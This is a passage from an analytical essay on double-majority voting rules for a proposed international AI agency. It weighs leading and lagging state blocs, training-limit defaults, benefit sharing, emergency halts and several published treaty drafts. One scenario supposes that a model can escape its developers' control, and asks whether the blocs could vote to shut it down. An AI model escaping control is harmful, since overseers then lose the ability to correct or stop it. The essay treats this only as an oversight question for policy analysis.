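| Leading states needed to block without lagging allies | All 12 are too few | 6 |
| Lagging states needed to block without leading allies | 21 | 21 |

The leading states gain a great deal from the separate counts. The lagging bloc is more than twice the size of the leading bloc, so its own count is again redundant unless many of its members abstain.

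The lagging bloc's count would matter if the agency replaced the two-thirds rule with a simple majority overall. The 12 leading states would then need 25 lagging allies to win, rather than the 19 they would need without separate counts.

### Interests that cross the line between blocs

The blocs disagree most clearly about technology transfer and money, because leading states would provide them and lagging states would receive them. A training limit divides states differently. If only the United States and China can afford training runs above the limit, it would not restrict the other ten leading states and may help them catch up. A lagging state that earns money from hosting foreign data centres could lose more from the limit than some leading states would.

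Political alliances also cross the line between AI-leading and AI-lagging states. The founders of WAICO include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). On many questions, China may agree more easily with these countries than with the United States, the other main member of the leading bloc.

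Some dangers also threaten everyone. If a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, governments would probably disagree about how seriously to take the evidence, and their wealth or computing power might not predict their votes well. The premise that the blocs have distinct interests is therefore reasonable for benefit-sharing but weak for safety, which is the main reason many people want an agency.

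### How the United States and China could lose in their own bloc

Suppose the agency votes on a limit that would affect only the United States and China. Seven of the other leading states and 33 lagging states vote yes. The motion has exactly 40 votes and a majority in both blocs, so it passes even though the United States, China, three other leading states and 15 lagging states oppose it.

The seven may welcome the result because the limit restrains their two strongest competitors. To block the limit, the United States and China need four of the other ten leading states to vote with them.

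Counting rich states separately would not have helped the United States in the pandemic vote either. Of the three opponents, only the United States and Israel belong to the Montreal Protocol's developed bloc, and two votes in that bloc would have been far too few to defeat the declaration.

A smaller chamber would give the United States and China more protection than the leading bloc of twelve. The table shows how many allies from the same bloc or chamber they would need to block a decision in the bloc of twelve, in a chamber with two other states, and with individual vetoes.

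| Arrangement | The United States and China both object | Only one of them objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc of 12, a majority must approve | 4 allies | 5 allies |
| Chamber of 4, a majority must approve | None | 1 ally |
| Chamber of 4, a majority must object | 1 ally | 2 allies |
| Individual vetoes | None | None |

The other eight leading states would then need a place. If they joined the lagging bloc, they would be eight of its 56 members. If the agency also needed approval from a separate chamber of these eight states, any four of them could block a decision.

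Individual vetoes would protect the United States and China from everyone, including each other, but no limit could bind either country without its consent. Even if the other 58 members all agreed that an American or Chinese model was dangerous, they could not stop it.

### One training limit, two defaults

As at the Seabed Authority, the default determines which side the voting rule protects. Suppose training runs above a certain size are legal unless the agency limits them. All 48 lagging states and five leading states vote for a limit, and seven leading states vote against. The limit wins 53 of the 60 votes but fails in the leading bloc, so training continues.

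Now suppose the founding treaty forbids such runs unless the agency permits them. The states have the same opinions as before, so a motion to permit the runs gets only seven votes and the ban stays. The next table shows the result for four levels of support assuming every state votes for the outcome it prefers.

| States that want a limit | Training legal by default | Training forbidden by default |
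|---|---|---|
| 7 leading and 33 lagging | Limited | Limited |
| 5 leading and 48 lagging | Unlimited | Limited |
| 28 lagging | Unlimited | Limited |
| 20 lagging | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the third row, all 12 leading states and 20 lagging ones want to train freely. Their 32 votes are a majority, but they need 40 to lift the ban.

The leading bloc's separate majority requirement protects developers from new restrictions, but if large runs are banned by default, it also helps rivals keep the ban in place. A state that wants permission for a large run needs votes from six of the other eleven leading states, many of which will be its competitors.

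Governments would therefore have to bargain over the default before they could judge whether the voting rule was fair. Leading states would probably refuse to join if the default banned large training runs, unless they already wanted a halt.

Lagging states can suffer even if the agency adopts nothing. Companies in leading countries can take over lagging states' markets, and a leading government can cut off their chip supply. Votes may also come too late. Under MIRI's draft, a state with credible evidence of forbidden AI work in another country may respond with sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort, and the agency's council reviews the action only afterwards. Since that council decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, either country could block a finding against itself.

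### Sharing benefits

If the lagging states propose that leading states give them a tenth of their AI revenue, six leading states can block the plan. No money is transferred unless the plan passes, so the double majority protects the states that would pay.

The lagging states' best leverage is that the leading states need at least 28 of their votes to adopt anything. The lagging states could, for example, demand a share of the revenue in exchange for supporting worldwide inspections. This works only if the leading states want the agency to act, because otherwise they have no reason to share the revenue.

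Benefits would be safer if they were written into the founding treaty. In a note separate from its overview of voting rules, Forethought proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries "in good standing". Half of that share would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. These countries would not have to win a vote every year to receive their share, but the project's members could still cut a country off because they would decide who is in good standing.

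### Stopping a dangerous model

Suppose testers find that a model in one leading country can escape its developers' control. An order to shut it down needs 40 votes, including seven from leading states. If six leading states doubt the evidence or want to protect their own industries, the model keeps running.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the agency's head, the Director-General, tighten training limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. MIRI's draft, which shares much of the text, includes the same power.

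In the agency of 60, six leading states could end such an order by refusing to extend it. If the order instead stayed in force until both blocs voted to lift it, either those six states or 21 lagging states could keep it in place.

In emergencies, it may be better to let *either* bloc extend a halt. Seven leading states or 25 lagging ones could then keep a suspect model offline for another 30 days, after which a longer halt would need both blocs. This makes sense if a false alarm does much less harm than a missed one. A bloc could abuse the power by halting one model after another to extract concessions, so the agency would need to limit how often it is used. The agency could follow the example of both treaty drafts, which cap surprise inspections at twenty a year in each country.

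### Changing the voting rule

If an ordinary double majority could change the voting rule, seven leading states and 33 lagging ones could abolish the separate counts. The lagging bloc could then outvote all 12 leading states. The seven might agree to this in return for money or a favourable training limit, and the other five could not stop them.

Unanimity would prevent this. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, any party can block a change to voting procedures by voting against it. But a single state that benefits from an outdated list of leading states could then keep that list in force, a serious problem in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

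A three-quarters majority in each bloc would be a compromise. A change would need nine votes from leading states and 36 from lagging states, so four leading states or 13 lagging ones could block it. The United States and China, acting together, would need two allies to block a change, instead of the four they need on ordinary decisions.

### Whether an outvoted power would stay

The assumption that outvoted states will comply is weakest for the states that matter most. The United States stayed outside the Seabed Authority even though seabed miners want a title that other countries recognise. An AI company needs no international title to train a model at home, so the United States would lack even this reason to join a similar body for AI.

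Aarne and Petrie offer a simple way to think about leaving. In their model, two powers have an agreement on AI, and staying in it is worth 1 to each. If one breaks the agreement, both start to race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe and *p* the chance that the first to defect would win if there were none. Defecting then pays if

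*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, a power should defect only if *p* is above 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think that good monitoring could keep *p* below that level, because the other side would notice a defection and respond quickly.

The model does not include voting, but it is easy to add. If a power loses a vote and the agreement is then worth only 0.8 to it, defecting is worthwhile when *p* is above 59 percent. A modest loss in an agency vote can make defection attractive even if monitoring is as good as before. The numbers are guesses, and governments do not decide this way, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

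Lagging states are much less likely than leading states to win an AI race. They also have more to lose by leaving the agreement, since both treaty drafts deny AI chips to countries outside it. They would therefore probably stay and comply after losing a vote, which makes them easier to exploit. The United States or China could leave, so other members would hesitate to outvote them even if the voting rule allowed it.

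The United States and China need other countries' cooperation if they want a lasting halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The pace of AI progress has made such estimates unreliable, but as long as other states could catch up, they have some bargaining power over leading states that want to stop.

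Other countries could also discourage states from leaving. Forethought mentions that countries in the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. It concedes that many such threats seem unlikely today but argues that governments might behave differently if they thought AGI was close. Several of these suppliers would belong to the leading bloc under some definitions, so the United States and China would have a practical reason to seek their votes.

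### Who decides in four proposals

None of these four plans for governing AI requires separate majorities of AI-leading and AI-lagging states.

| Proposal | Who decides ordinary matters | Can others outvote the United States? | Can others outvote China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | No | No |
| If Anyone Builds It | A council of 15, by majority | Yes | Yes |
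| Forethought | Member countries, by equity | No | Yes, if it joins |
| Aarne and Petrie | A small group of approvers, unanimously | No, if it is an approver | No, if it is an approver |

MIRI's draft protects the two leading powers from each other. If they cannot agree, the council adopts nothing and the existing limits stay in force. Each can veto the technical staff's decisions, and the two can amend the treaty without any other country's agreement. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council does not have to act on their suggestions.

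The veto extends to individual projects. A run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even if the developer is in Brazil or France. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more realistic, and expect other powerful states might join it. Under the draft's consensus rule, each new member would also get a veto.

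The If Anyone Builds It draft has a much broader council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and countries elect ten more members on a geographical basis. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If the council has not reached consensus on a technical change after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Eight states could therefore lower the training limit against the wishes of the United States and China. If only the minimum of ten members were present, six votes would be enough.

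The same draft is more lenient on mid-sized training runs than MIRI's. If the agency does not respond to a reported run within 30 days, the run can go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. MIRI's draft requires explicit approval, so a run cannot go ahead without a response. A developer in a lagging country would therefore face quite different rules under the two drafts, even though their limits are nearly the same.

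Forethought's project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created to run communications satellites together. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and could make most decisions alone. Eight other founders, all American allies, would hold 15 percent between them. For major decisions, such as releasing a model, the main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The second requirement protects the other founders, because the United States needs the agreement of at least five of the eight, but it does not protect countries outside the group.

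The draft treaty in the same note omits the founders' count. It also allows companies to buy non-voting equity, which could give the United States even more control. If at least 22 percent of the equity carried no votes and the project excluded it from the total, the American 52 percent would be at least two thirds of the rest, and the United States could make major decisions alone too. Forethought admits that its arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only one the United States would accept.

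Aarne and Petrie come closest to proposing a bloc majority. In the system they favour, AI chips accept new rules only if every approver, each a major state or group of states, signs them. They suggest that smaller states could act together as one "collective approver". If the three approvers were the United States, China and a bloc of 48 lagging states that decided by majority, any new rule would need the votes of at least 25 lagging states. Without a two-thirds rule, this requirement would not be redundant.

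They also consider replacing approvers with a supermajority, in which a new rule needs *k* of *n* votes. A state can block a rule alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes, and they expect major states to insist on that many. Some states might accept fewer if they did not know whether they would be in the minority. But the United States and China can already guess that restrictions on the most advanced AI would fall mainly on them.

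A full double majority is not among the usual options for AI, though someone may have proposed one elsewhere. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the voting rule as an open question and describes the choice as between consensus and simple majority.

### AI organisations in late 2026

WAICO is the new organisation most like a general AI agency. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent body, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance, but does not explain how members will vote. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) cites a Chinese briefing from November that counted 38 founding members.

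A double majority in WAICO might give China a veto, because China is by most measures the only founder that clearly leads in AI and so might be the only member of a leading bloc. WAICO could protect its other members from China by requiring a majority of them, but it could not bind the United States, which is not among the reported founders.

The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the negotiations, limited both to non-military AI. States need bloc majorities less to protect them from a panel that assesses evidence or a forum for discussion than from an agency that can shut down a data centre.

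The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves the main conflict between AI-leading and AI-lagging states, over who may build the most capable models, largely to other negotiations.

### Delay

AI can change faster than governments can agree. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen to a third each year. If the agency took a year to lower a training limit, as it would under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, developers could by then get as much from a legal training run as they got a year earlier from one three times the size. After three years, the equivalent run would be 27 times the size.

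Counting votes by bloc takes no longer than counting them together. The If Anyone Builds It draft allows only a day for consensus before a vote, and an agency with a double majority could do the same. The slow part is persuading enough states. Dropping the two-thirds rule would help, because a decision could then pass with seven votes from the leading bloc and 25 from the lagging one, a total of 32 instead of 40.

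The agency could also have the limit fall by two thirds every year unless both blocs voted to stop it. This would keep up with the historical trend but not with a sudden breakthrough, so the agency would still need emergency powers. Scher and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

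In Aarne and Petrie's design, the rules for AI chips expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chips shut down unless the approvers renew them. This forces governments to keep negotiating, but it also lets any approver threaten to shut down everyone's chips. To prevent that, a majority of approvers could extend the old rules. With only three approvers, however, two could then make demands of the third.

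### Deals between the leaders of each bloc

A double majority is meant to make the blocs check each other, but their most powerful members may prefer to make a deal. All 12 leading states could offer 28 lagging states cheap access to AI in exchange for their votes for a rule that bans new developers. The rule would have 40 votes and a majority in both blocs. The other 20 lagging states, including any that had hoped to build their own models, would lose.

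Members make deals under every voting rule, but under this one the leading states at least have to offer something in return for 28 votes. They might not have to offer much, however, because they could choose the 28 countries with the least interest in developing AI.

Guaranteed rights would protect the other 20 better than votes would. Aarne and Petrie suggest a *baseline ruleset*, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips would always allow what it covered, whatever new rules the approvers signed. It could cover small computations and certain models that authorities had already found safe. They warn that building this into early versions of the chips would be technically very difficult. A treaty could contain similar guarantees without special hardware, though a country would then depend on others to honour them.

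### Decisions by staff

Many of the agency's most important choices would never reach a vote. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, staff can pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities until they consider it safe. They can also extend the 30-day review of a proposed run as often as they like, subject to an appeal. The article on emergency powers does not stop the Director-General from replacing an expired emergency order with a similar one. A government could lose months of work this way even if both blocs would have voted in its favour.

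Members could require both blocs to approve the Director-General's appointment and let a majority of either bloc dismiss the Director-General. In the 60-member agency, seven leading states or 25 lagging ones could then remove someone they considered biased. But a Director-General who could lose the job so easily might hesitate to act against a leading state's most important company.

A less risky rule would let a majority of either bloc demand a full vote on a staff order within a few days. The order would stay in force until the vote. If both blocs had to support the order for it to continue, six leading states could still end a justified halt. If both blocs had to oppose the order for it to end, staff could keep a run on hold with the support of only one bloc.
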